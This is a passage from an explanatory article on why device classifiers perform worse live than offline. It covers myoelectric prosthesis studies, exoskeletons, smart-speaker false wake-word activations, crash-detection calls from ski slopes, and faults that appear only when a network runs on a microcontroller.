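| Neural network | 91.7% | 69.8% | 69.8% |
| Support vector machine | 84.8% | 43.0% | 47.3% |
| Regulatory feedback network | 81.0% | 60.9% | 64.2% |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation | 70.3% | 47.6% | 55.1% |
| Self-organising map | 64.6% | 35.5% | 42.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | 63.1% | 33.3% | 38.9% |

Every classifier's accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower in live use than offline. Abbaspour and colleagues put the difference between the best offline accuracy (97.9%) and the best live accuracy (69.8%) at "around 14%", but it is about 28 points.

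The offline ranking was still useful. Its rank correlation with the live ranking is 0.8, where 1 would mean the same order. A developer who picked LDA for its offline score would have done well, because the three best classifiers were within 1.5 points of each other live. The offline scores were misleading in the middle of the table, where the support vector machine scored 4 points higher than the regulatory feedback network offline but 18 points lower live. Speed probably explains little of this difference, although Abbaspour and colleagues suggest that the support vector machine was too slow. Its offline testing time was 2.43 ms, compared with 2.20 ms for LDA.

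Most people had similar offline accuracies, but their real-time accuracies varied widely. The person with the most experience of the software did best.

### Why the two scores differ

For the offline test, Abbaspour and colleagues cut 15% off each end of every contraction, shuffled the remaining windows, and tested on 40% of them. Neighbouring windows shared three quarters of their readings, so some information about the test windows inevitably leaked into the training data. That leakage alone is unlikely to explain LDA's drop of 29 points. LDA keeps only the average of each class and a spread common to all classes, so it gains little from training on near-copies of the test windows.

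Shuffling the windows also hid the differences between contractions. Windows from all three contractions of a movement were used for both training and testing, but the live test used new contractions that the user made later in the same session.

In the gesture study by Lee and colleagues, accuracy fell from 94.0% on shuffled windows, which overlapped by 90%, to 61.6% on a later round. That is a drop of 32 points with nobody using the classifier, compared with 22 points for Abbaspour's neural network in a live test. The studies used different gestures and electrodes, so the drops are not directly comparable, but Lee's result shows that a gap this large can arise before a user reacts to the classifier's output.

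The start of a movement is another likely source of errors. Ortiz-Catalan and colleagues trimmed their recordings in the same way and tested three classifiers live on 15 people. LDA fell from 92.1% to 67.1%, a neural network from 91.2% to 60.9%, and a regulatory feedback network from 83.5% to 67.4%. (Later papers sometimes report this as a drop from 92.1% to 67.4%, which combines two different classifiers.)

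With LDA, the first correct prediction came after 0.62 seconds on average, including 0.2 seconds to fill the first window. The other 0.42 seconds are enough for about seven wrong predictions before the first correct one. Real-time accuracy was 67.1%, or about ten errors for every 20 correct predictions. Roughly seven of those ten errors therefore came before the first correct prediction, in a part of the movement that the offline test mostly excluded. Even with no errors after the first correct prediction, real-time accuracy would be only 74%.

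This estimate is rough, and it doesn't apply to Abbaspour's test. LDA had almost the same real-time accuracy in that test, but completing a movement took 4.8 seconds instead of 1.9. The software was probably making predictions less often than every 50 ms, so fewer of the errors would fall in the first half-second.

Real-time accuracy can also be too high, because both studies left out movements that users failed to complete. Suppose someone makes a fist with 20 correct predictions out of 25, then tries to point and gets only 15 right out of 200 before time runs out. The reported real-time accuracy is 80%, but only 35 of the 225 predictions, or 16%, were correct. Nearest neighbours had the shortest average completion time in Abbaspour's test, 3.85 seconds, but users completed only 39% of movements with it, and the average excluded the difficult movements. *Neurostimulation artifact removal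 for implantable sensors improves signal clarity* avoids this problem for completion times by recording the full time limit for every failure.

Offline and real-time accuracy measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't directly measure how much worse the classifier works in real time. Offline accuracy covers all windows from the steady part of a contraction. Real-time accuracy includes the start of the contraction, stops at the twentieth correct prediction and excludes failed movements. The completion rate is easier to interpret. Even the best classifiers failed on more than a quarter of movements.

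### When higher accuracy did not help users

*Is User Calibration Still Necessary for Continuous Myoelectric Control?* (Hariri, Englehart and Scheme, October 2026), a comparison that avoided shuffled windows, still found that offline accuracy did not predict live performance. Sixteen people with intact arms moved a cursor to targets on a screen. They opened or closed the hand or bent the wrist either way to move the cursor in four directions, and contracted harder to move it faster. They had 8 seconds to reach each target and had to stay inside it for 0.75 seconds.

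Each person used nine controllers without knowing which was which. Three were calibrated, meaning the researchers had trained them on the user's own recordings. They had trained the other six only on recordings from 306 other people. For the offline test, each person made every gesture once more after the calibration recordings. The table shows five of the controllers. Path efficiency is the straight-line distance divided by the distance the cursor travelled.

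| Training data | Offline accuracy | Targets reached | Path efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other people, basic version | 71.3% | 65.1% | 63.8% |
| Other people, without the start and end of gestures | 72.7% | 72.7% | 64.2% |
| Other people, with scaling that adapts during use | 59.9% | 69.4% | 65.0% |
| Basic version, then five repetitions by the user | 90.6% | 67.2% | 59.7% |
| Five repetitions by the user only | 89.9% | 67.9% | 55.7% |

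The best calibrated controller had an offline accuracy of 90.6%, and the best calibration-free one had 73.1%. The completion rate was 1.8 percentage points higher with calibration-free control, a difference well within chance. All six calibration-free controllers gave more direct paths than any of the three calibrated ones. Across the nine controllers, the correlation between offline accuracy and completion rate was −0.27, which is not significant.

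The clearest comparison is between the first and fourth rows, which describe the same network before and after calibration. Calibrating with five repetitions of each gesture raised its offline accuracy by 19 points and its completion rate by 2, but made the cursor's path less direct. Hariri and colleagues suggest that calibration fits the network to a few minutes of contractions made on request in one posture. People contract their muscles differently when chasing a target, and a network trained on hundreds of people may handle that variation better.

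An offline test can also underestimate a classifier, as it did with the controller that uses adaptive scaling. This controller updates the averages and spreads it uses for scaling as new data arrive. The offline recording began with rest and contained only 3 seconds of each gesture, so the controller was still scaling its signals mainly by resting values when the gestures began. In live use, it did better than the basic version.

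The correlation of −0.27 comes from only nine controllers, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.8 to +0.5. Five of the six calibration-free controllers had offline accuracies within 2 points of each other, so the study could not show whether accuracy matters among similar controllers. The calibrated controllers also set the cursor speed from the user's own strength, while the calibration-free controllers used a range taken from the 306 other people. This made their cursors slower and therefore easier to steer, but they still gave more direct paths when Hariri and colleagues adjusted for speed. Everyone completed the study in a single session, immediately after calibration, and nobody had lost a limb.

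These results don't necessarily conflict with the rank correlation of 0.8 in Abbaspour's table. Those nine classifiers were all trained on the same recordings, and their offline accuracies ranged from 63% to 98%. Offline accuracy can reveal a poor classifier under those conditions. It is much less reliable for comparing a classifier trained on the user's recordings with one trained on other people's, because the test recording resembles the first one's training data more closely.

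Other offline measures may predict usability better. Hariri and colleagues cite two studies of calibrated systems in which the separability of the training data (how far apart the features of different movements are) and its repeatability (how similar a person's repeated contractions are) did so. Suppose a feature averages 1.0, 1.6 and 2.2 in three thumbs-up contractions and 1.3, 1.9 and 2.5 in three pointing contractions, and varies little within each one. A nearest-neighbour classifier could score 100% on shuffled windows but would classify a new thumbs-up at 1.9 as pointing. A measure of repeatability would reveal the problem before anyone used the classifier. Nobody has yet tested whether these measures also explain the differences between calibrated and calibration-free control.

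### Devices with a small or uneven gap

A classifier can score almost as well live as it does offline. In *Uncertainty-Aware Ankle Exoskeleton Control*, Tourk, Galoaa and colleagues (2025) tested motorised boots that assist walking and jogging. A classifier switches the assistance off when the wearer does something unfamiliar, such as jumping or sitting down. Its F1 score was 90.3% offline and 89.3% when three new people wore the boots on an outdoor course.

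The J-statistic, which is sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, fell much further in the same tests, from 92.3% to 74.4%. Sensitivity fell from 96.2% to 90.1%, so the false-positive rate must have risen from about 4% to about 16%. The F1 score hid this because positive windows were more common in the live test. According to the published figures, they made up 57% of the live test and about a fifth of the offline one. At the offline base rate, the live error rates would have given an F1 score of about 70%.

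False positives appear to be the more dangerous error. Tourk and colleagues' results only make sense if the positive class is walking and jogging, although they say it is unfamiliar movement. When they left out the stairs, which they had defined as unfamiliar, precision changed but sensitivity did not. A false positive therefore means that the boots could push at the ankle during a movement they were not designed for.

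Many of these errors happened on a flight of unusually shallow stairs, where accuracy was 71%, compared with 89% on standard stairs. The offline test also contained no changes between familiar and unfamiliar movement. On the outdoor course, accuracy was 65.5% within half a second of such a change and 89.1% the rest of the time. Tourk and colleagues warn against comparing the two tests directly, since the people and many of the tasks were different.

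The gap between offline and live accuracy also seems small for one of the two classifiers in a back-support device. Khatavkar, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Semi-active Back Support Device with Adaptive Force Profiles*, used 0.3-second windows to classify whether the wearer was standing, bending, stooping or straightening up. They chose the window length and features because accuracy exceeded 90% in preliminary tests. Live accuracy was 93.5%. A second classifier estimated whether the wearer was lifting 0, 7.5 or 15 kg and was right 85.2% of the time, but without an offline figure we can't tell how much accuracy it lost in live use.

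This live test was fairly easy because the classifiers were trained on the three users' own lifts, the task allowed only three weights, and a filter smoothed the live decisions. Trunk angle is also a good indicator of whether someone is standing or stooping, while many hand movements use the same forearm muscles.

A breath-holding switch performed better in live use than in offline tests. *Development of a Brain–Computer Interface Toggle Switch with Low False-Positive Rate* (Han, Kim and Im, 2020) describes the switch, which is designed to let people with severe paralysis turn on a brain-controlled system by holding their breath. An optical pulse sensor detects how breathing affects blood flow. In recordings of five people, the classifier distinguished breath-holding from normal breathing 88.5% of the time with a 10-second window. When seven people used the switch live, all 35 attempts succeeded,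 with 0.02 false activations a minute, or about one an hour.

The switch made one decision a second, so if 11.5% of its decisions during normal breathing were wrong, it would produce about 400 false positives an hour. To prevent this, Han and colleagues required three decisions for normal breathing followed by three for breath-holding. They also moved the sensor from the finger to the forearm for the live test, so the rule may not explain the whole improvement.

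The success rate of 100% is less impressive because users held their breath until the switch turned on, which took 10.6 seconds on average. Han and colleagues visited ten patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that gradually causes paralysis. The patients could hold their breath for 18 seconds on average, but one of the two most severely affected managed only 10 seconds. The false-activation rate is uncertain because it is based on two activations in about 111 minutes of watching videos. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 4 an hour.

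### How users correct errors and cause new ones

Researchers usually record training data without feedback. In *Non-weight-bearing neural control of a powered transfemoral prosthesis*, for example, patients first tried to move their missing leg to match a photograph, and saw the results only later, when they controlled a virtual or physical leg. With feedback, users can experiment and learn to work around errors, especially consistent ones. If a light contraction reliably opens the hand but a strong one rotates it, a user can learn to contract lightly. This may explain why some people in earlier research that Hariri and colleagues cite could control a system well even though its offline accuracy was below 40%.

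Abbaspour and colleagues expect practice to narrow the gap between offline and live accuracy, though it does not necessarily close it. In *Improving the Robustness of Real-Time Myoelectric Pattern Recognition against Arm Position Changes*, people with amputations practised for more than 30 minutes before a motion test in several arm positions. Abbaspour and colleagues report offline accuracies of 84% to 93% and completion rates of 65% to 77% for that study. Accuracy and completion rate are different measures, so the size of the remaining gap is unclear.

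How easily a user can recover from errors also depends on when they happen and whether they come in a row, so two classifiers with the same accuracy can be very different to use. In Hariri's task, the cursor moved at roughly 240 pixels a second on average, and the classifier made a decision every 25 ms. One wrong window moved the cursor about 6 pixels in the wrong direction, which hardly matters on the way to a target. Eight wrong windows in a row moved it about 48 pixels, enough to push it out of the smallest target, which was 24 pixels wide. The user then had to steer back and start the 0.75-second wait again.

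The motion test largely doesn't measure this, because a wrong prediction only delays the user. The target achievement control test, which Ortiz-Catalan and colleagues also include in their software, is more realistic. The user moves a virtual limb into a given posture and holds it there. A wrong prediction moves the limb away from the target, and the user has to make the opposite movement to bring it back.

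Delay causes errors even if every decision is eventually correct. A classifier with a 200 ms window needs about 100 ms to detect that the user has relaxed. At 240 pixels a second, the cursor travels another 24 pixels in that time, the full width of the smallest target. The user then has to reverse, which adds another change of movement, and classifiers tend to make mistakes during these changes.

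Some devices change the user's movements directly. The boots in Tourk's study push at the ankle, which alters the wearer's gait and therefore the next sensor readings. A push at the wrong moment could make the next step less like the classifier's training data.

Users may also lose trust in a device and change how they use it. Hariri and colleagues suggest that some people may have moved the cursor more slowly with a controller they trusted less. Ortiz-Catalan and colleagues found that high offline accuracy gave a false sense of reliability, and that users became frustrated when the system didn't behave as they expected. A few errors may be enough to make exoskeleton wearers lose trust. Tourk and colleagues cite an experiment in which trust fell when the device unexpectedly withheld assistance on 2% to 5% of steps. On the outdoor course, their own classifier failed to recognise level walking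 about 11% of the time.

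## Reports from devices in use

A live test lasts a few hours at most, so it can't measure an error that happens once a month. Commercial products run for much longer and in many more places, and outsiders can count some of their errors. Engineers have also found faults that appear only when a classifier runs on the device.

### Smart speakers in front of a television

A smart speaker runs a small wake-word detector all the time. When the detector triggers, a light comes on and the speaker starts sending audio to the company's servers. Two research groups measured how often commercial speakers do this when nobody has said the wake word.

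In *When Speakers Are All Ears*, Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020) played the same 134 hours of television series twice to seven smart speakers in the United States. A camera recorded when each speaker lit up. They searched the subtitles from 20 seconds before each activation to 20 seconds after, and counted it as false if the wake word was missing.

Dubois and colleagues' headline figure of up to 0.95 false activations an hour is the highest among 132 combinations of speaker, wake word and series. It amounts to about ten activations in 11 hours of *Riverdale*. The speaker with the most false activations overall had 54. Dubois and colleagues counted a moment only once even if it set off the speaker in both rounds, so the total over both rounds was between 54 and 108 in 268 hours, or 0.2 to 0.4 an hour. Press reports of up to 19 activations a day came from preliminary findings, which Dubois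 and colleagues have since replaced.

Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, put 11 speakers in a soundproof chamber, a metre from a loudspeaker, with a light sensor taped to each one. They played 13 day-long collections of English sound twice, replayed every suspicious moment ten times, and had two people confirm that nobody had said the wake word. Twelve of the collections were television, news and people reading aloud. The thirteenth was conversation recorded at dinner parties:

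| Wake word | False activations, 12 days of broadcasts and reading | False activations, 1 day of dinner parties |
|---|---|---|
| Cortana | 197 | 1 |
| Alexa | 99 | 1 |
| Computer | 77 | 3 |
| Amazon | 57 | 10 |
| Echo | 43 | 0 |
| OK/Hey Google | 16 | 7 |
| Hey Siri | 8 | 1 |

On broadcasts and reading, the Google speaker was one of the two most reliable and the Cortana speaker was by far the worst. At the dinner parties, the Google speaker had seven false activations and the Cortana speaker had one. Schönherr and colleagues attribute the low total at the parties to fewer spoken words, but that can't explain why two wake words did worse there. Although one day of conversation is a small sample, the reversal suggests that a false-alarm rate measured on television may not apply to dinner conversation.

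Many false activations came from speech that sounded like the wake word, such as "a lesson" for "Alexa" and "commuter" for "Computer". Others had no obvious cause, and Dubois's team often couldn't reproduce them by reading the subtitles aloud. None of Schönherr's speakers activated during about six hours of noise without speech, so a developer who tested only on noise would have found no false activations.

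A recording that activated a speaker once did not always do so again. Schönherr and colleagues explain that the speaker's windows start at slightly different points in the recording each time, which can push a borderline score over the threshold. In Dubois's experiment, most false activations recurred in less than a quarter of the rounds. On Schönherr's Amazon and Google speakers, about three quarters recurred in at least four of ten replays. The results differ partly because Schönherr's team discarded any activation that never recurred. A sound that activates the speaker one time in ten has a 35% chance of not activating it in any of ten replays, in which case the team would have discarded it.

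The count also depends on what we call a false alarm. After the speaker lights up, a larger classifier on the company's servers checks the recording for the wake word. For most wake words, about half of the false activations passed this second check, but only 8 of Cortana's 197 did. The Cortana speaker had the most false alarms if we count every time it lit up by mistake, but very few if we count only unwanted replies.

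Neither study measured a real household. When Schönherr played television series, the Alexa speaker had 31 false activations in 120 hours, so three hours of television a day would cause fewer than one a day on average. The figures date from 2019 and 2020, and companies can update their detectors at any time.

*Not All Speech Is Intent* (Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav, 2026) examines 3,667 activations of a commercial voice assistant by actual users. Human labelers judged 1,309 of them (36%) to be unintentional. The share in daily use may differ, because a test collection need not be a random sample. The study also tested whether a language model could detect the unintentional activations from the transcript, the sound and the context. At one threshold, the model caught 25% of them and wrongly blocked 11% of the real requests made in difficult conditions. When it also used patterns from earlier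 mistakes, it caught 41% and wrongly blocked 6.5%, but the test included some of the mistakes that had supplied the patterns.

### Crash calls from ski slopes

Apple added crash detection to its new phones and watches in September 2022. If the sensors detect what looks like a severe car crash and the owner doesn't cancel the alert during a short countdown, the device calls the emergency services. Within weeks, dispatchers in Warren County, Ohio, had received at least six such calls from the Kings Island amusement park. The dispatch centre in Summit County, Colorado, which covers several ski areas, received 185 automated crash calls between 13 and 22 January 2023. In Nagano, Japan, a regional fire department received 919 emergency calls in just over five weeks that winter, of which 134 were mistaken calls, mainly from skiers.

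Apple said it had trained its crash-detection algorithms on more than a million hours of driving and crash data. A skier who falls or stops hard can produce a jolt similar to that of a car crash, and may not notice the countdown to an emergency call on a phone inside a padded jacket.

The error rate per device may still have been very low. If 10,000 people with these devices skied in Summit County for five hours a day, they would have skied 500,000 hours over the ten days, with one false call every 2,700 hours. Someone who skis 100 hours a year would cause a false call about once in 27 years, but the dispatch centre would receive 18 a day. A field test of a few hundred hours would probably have missed the problem.

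Apple released updates with "optimizations" to crash detection in November 2022 and February 2023, but its release notes did not explain what had changed. The company might have added skiing to the training data, or it might have raised a threshold, which would make the feature miss more real crashes. The dispatch centres' counts are not enough to tell which change it made.

### Why missed events stay hidden

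Dispatchers can record a false crash call, but when a device misses a crash, it makes no call for them to record. A fall that a wristband misses also goes uncounted unless the wearer or a relative reports it. A company that relies on complaints and call records will therefore learn much more about false alarms than about misses, and may keep raising the detection threshold without noticing that its devices miss more crashes or falls.

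Measuring misses requires a separate record of what happened. Dubois's team used the subtitles, which contained the word "computer" 60 times. Only 12 of these set off a speaker configured to respond to the word, and a log of activations would have omitted the other 48. Those 48 were not necessarily errors, since nobody was giving the speaker a command, and the researchers suspect that the detector is designed to ignore a wake word used in passing.

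In homes, researchers have to make this record themselves. *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants* (2024) describes a study in which researchers placed 15 smart speakers with older people for four weeks each and matched separate audio recordings to Amazon's logs. The speakers were in place for about 10,000 hours, but the team collected only 20 hours and 40 minutes of material, with 2,552 exchanges.

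Medical devices have better field data. In *Multimodal nocturnal seizure detection in children with epilepsy* (2023), van Westrhenen and colleagues followed 53 children who wore a seizure-detecting armband at home for two months. The median sensitivity was 100%, and the median false-alarm rate was 0.04 an hour, or roughly one every two nights. But results varied between children, with sensitivity as low as 46% and false-alarm rates as high as 0.53 an hour.

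Saraswat and colleagues use people's reactions as a partial substitute for a separate record. If a user says "stop" or ignores the reply, the activation was probably false. If the user repeats a request, the system probably blocked a real activation. These signals are noisy, and they cannot reveal a missed fall, because an unconscious person can't react.

Companies could calculate false-activation rates from their own recordings, but somebody would have to listen to the recordings and label them, which also intrudes on users' privacy. Schönherr and colleagues recount that many companies paused this practice after the press revealed it in 2019, causing an uproar. Companies also have little reason to publish a figure that competitors or claimants could use against them.

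A lawsuit over Google Assistant shows how hard it is to count false activations. In 2022, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ordered Google to hand over whole sampled queries, partly because the two sides disagreed about how to identify a false activation. In October 2026, the court approved a settlement in which Google denies wrongdoing. *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval* (Rijo, 2026) reports that about 1.49 million people filed claims, but that number doesn't measure how often the devices made mistakes.

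In a similar case against Amazon, people who had not registered an Alexa device themselves could not seek damages as a group under state wiretap laws. They had offered no method for counting each person's unauthorised recordings, according to MLex's *Alexa users get one class certified in US privacy suit against Amazon* (2025). Top Class Actions (2026) reports that a judge later found Amazon had disclosed the possibility of accidental activations. Customers who read such a disclosure still don't know how often to expect them.

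### Faults that appear only on the device

Unlike in the cases described so far, the classifier on the device sometimes differs from the one the developers tested, because the device computes something different from the developers' computer.

Suppose the wristband's classifier expects 50 readings a second, but a wrong setting makes the sensor deliver 25. A window of 128 readings then covers 5.12 seconds instead of 2.56, and walking at two steps a second looks like walking at four. If the sensor works at the right rate but the processor loses a tenth of the readings, the same walk looks like 2.2 steps a second. If the software assumes a range of ±4 g but the sensor is set to ±8 g, every reading comes out at half its true value, so a 3 g impact looks like 1.5 g. None of these faults causes an error message, so the device keeps making decisions, and a cross-validation score computed from correct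 recordings stays the same.

Qiu and colleagues built ML-EXray (2021) to find faults in networks running on devices. It logs each step on the device and compares the log with one from a reference version. They found that accuracy could drop by more than 10% when developers moved a network from the cloud to a device, often because the two versions prepared the input differently. Correcting the faults improved performance by up to 30%.

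Another cause is reduced precision. Small processors often store a network's weights as 8-bit or 4-bit whole numbers to save memory and time. In *Oído*, Varela Sánchez and Martín-Coello Juárez (2026) measured the effect on a speech recogniser they had fitted onto a five-dollar microcontroller. At full precision, it got 3.68% of words wrong on clear speech. With 8-bit weights the figure was 3.70%, but rounding the weights to 4 bits raised it to 14.1%. Four bits allow only 16 values, so rounding moves many weights far from their trained values. Retraining the network with 4-bit weights brought the error rate down to 4.6%.

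A tiny rounding difference can change the output. The first version of the recogniser gave the same transcript on a laptop and on the board for only 22 of 27 clips. Varela Sánchez and Martín-Coello Juárez traced the differences to the laptop's mathematics library, which rounded the last bit of some features differently. This changed the transcript only on a few difficult clips, where two words had almost equal scores and the last bit decided between them. After they replaced the library functions with their own, all 18 clips in a new test matched, up from 14.

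The board and the laptop can disagree without the board being worse. On 12 Spanish clips, the board got 9.3% of words wrong and the laptop 7.3%, but the clips contained only 205 words, so the difference was about four words. *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (Cidon et al., 2021) compares the same image classifier on several phones. The phones disagreed on 14% to 17% of images, mainly because they processed and compressed photographs differently. Accuracy alone does not show this disagreement. If two phones each misclassify 10 of 100 images but not the same 10, both are 90% accurate, yet they disagree on up to 20.

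A device can also compute the right answer too late. The first version of the speech recogniser needed almost two seconds to process each second of sound. It started work while a clip was still playing, but when clips of 4 to 11 seconds played at normal speed, the final text appeared 4 to 11 seconds after the end. A detector that slow would fill an 8-second buffer after about 16 seconds and have to discard some of the sound. The redesigned version finishes within half a second on average, but it makes more mistakes.

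One developer reported that a cough detector found 90% of 571 held-out coughs in the design tool but none in dozens of live trials on a small board. The developer then played the same recorded cough to the board twice. The first time, the board ran the classifier itself and classified the cough as background noise. The second time, the board only passed the sound from its microphone to the full-precision classifier in the design tool, which recognised the cough with scores of 95% and 83% in two neighbouring windows.

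This makes a faulty microphone or an unusual cough an unlikely cause. The cause could still be how the board computes its features, the conversion to lower precision, or the rule that combines successive windows. The case shows that a detector with a good test score can fail completely on a board, but not how often this happens, because developers whose boards work properly rarely write about them.

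### Comparing the two versions stage by stage

To find a fault like this, a developer can feed one stored recording to both versions and compare their results after each stage. With the same input, the first stage at which the results clearly differ is where to look:

| First clear difference | Possible causes |
|---|---|
| Features | Different filter, scaling constants or window boundaries |
| Output of one network layer | Reduced precision or a faulty calculation in that layer |
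| Class scores | Wrong scaling of the output, or classes in a different order |
| Alarms | Different threshold, smoothing rule or timing |

Varela Sánchez and Martín-Coello Juárez used this method when their recogniser produced wrong transcripts with both of the chip's processor cores running. They computed a hash of every layer's output, a short code that changes if even one bit of the output changes. With one core, all 166 hashes were the same in every run and matched those from an emulator. With two cores, the first wrong hash was always in layer 1 or 2. The fault disappeared when they slowed the processor from 240 to 160 MHz. They never found the cause, but they knew enough to go back to one core. The two-core version worked correctly in the emulator, so testing only there would have missed the fault.

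Hashes are useful only if the two versions should match exactly. An 8-bit network never matches a full-precision one bit for bit, so the developer has to compare the numbers themselves and look for a sudden jump in the difference. A feature that is 0.412 on the computer and 0.409 on the device is probably fine, but 0.206 on the device would suggest a scaling error.

Like a streaming replay, this test bypasses the sensor, so it can't detect a wrong sampling rate, a wrong gain or readings lost during capture. To find those faults, the developer has to save the raw readings from the device while it runs live, then process them on the computer. If the computer makes the same mistakes on those readings, the fault is in the readings or the classifier's training; if it classifies them correctly, the fault is in the device's own processing. The cough developer almost ran this test, but played the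 sound twice instead of saving it once, so the two versions never received exactly the same input. Saving the board's own features for a single cough and running them through the full-precision classifier would show whether the fault arose before or after the features reached the classifier.
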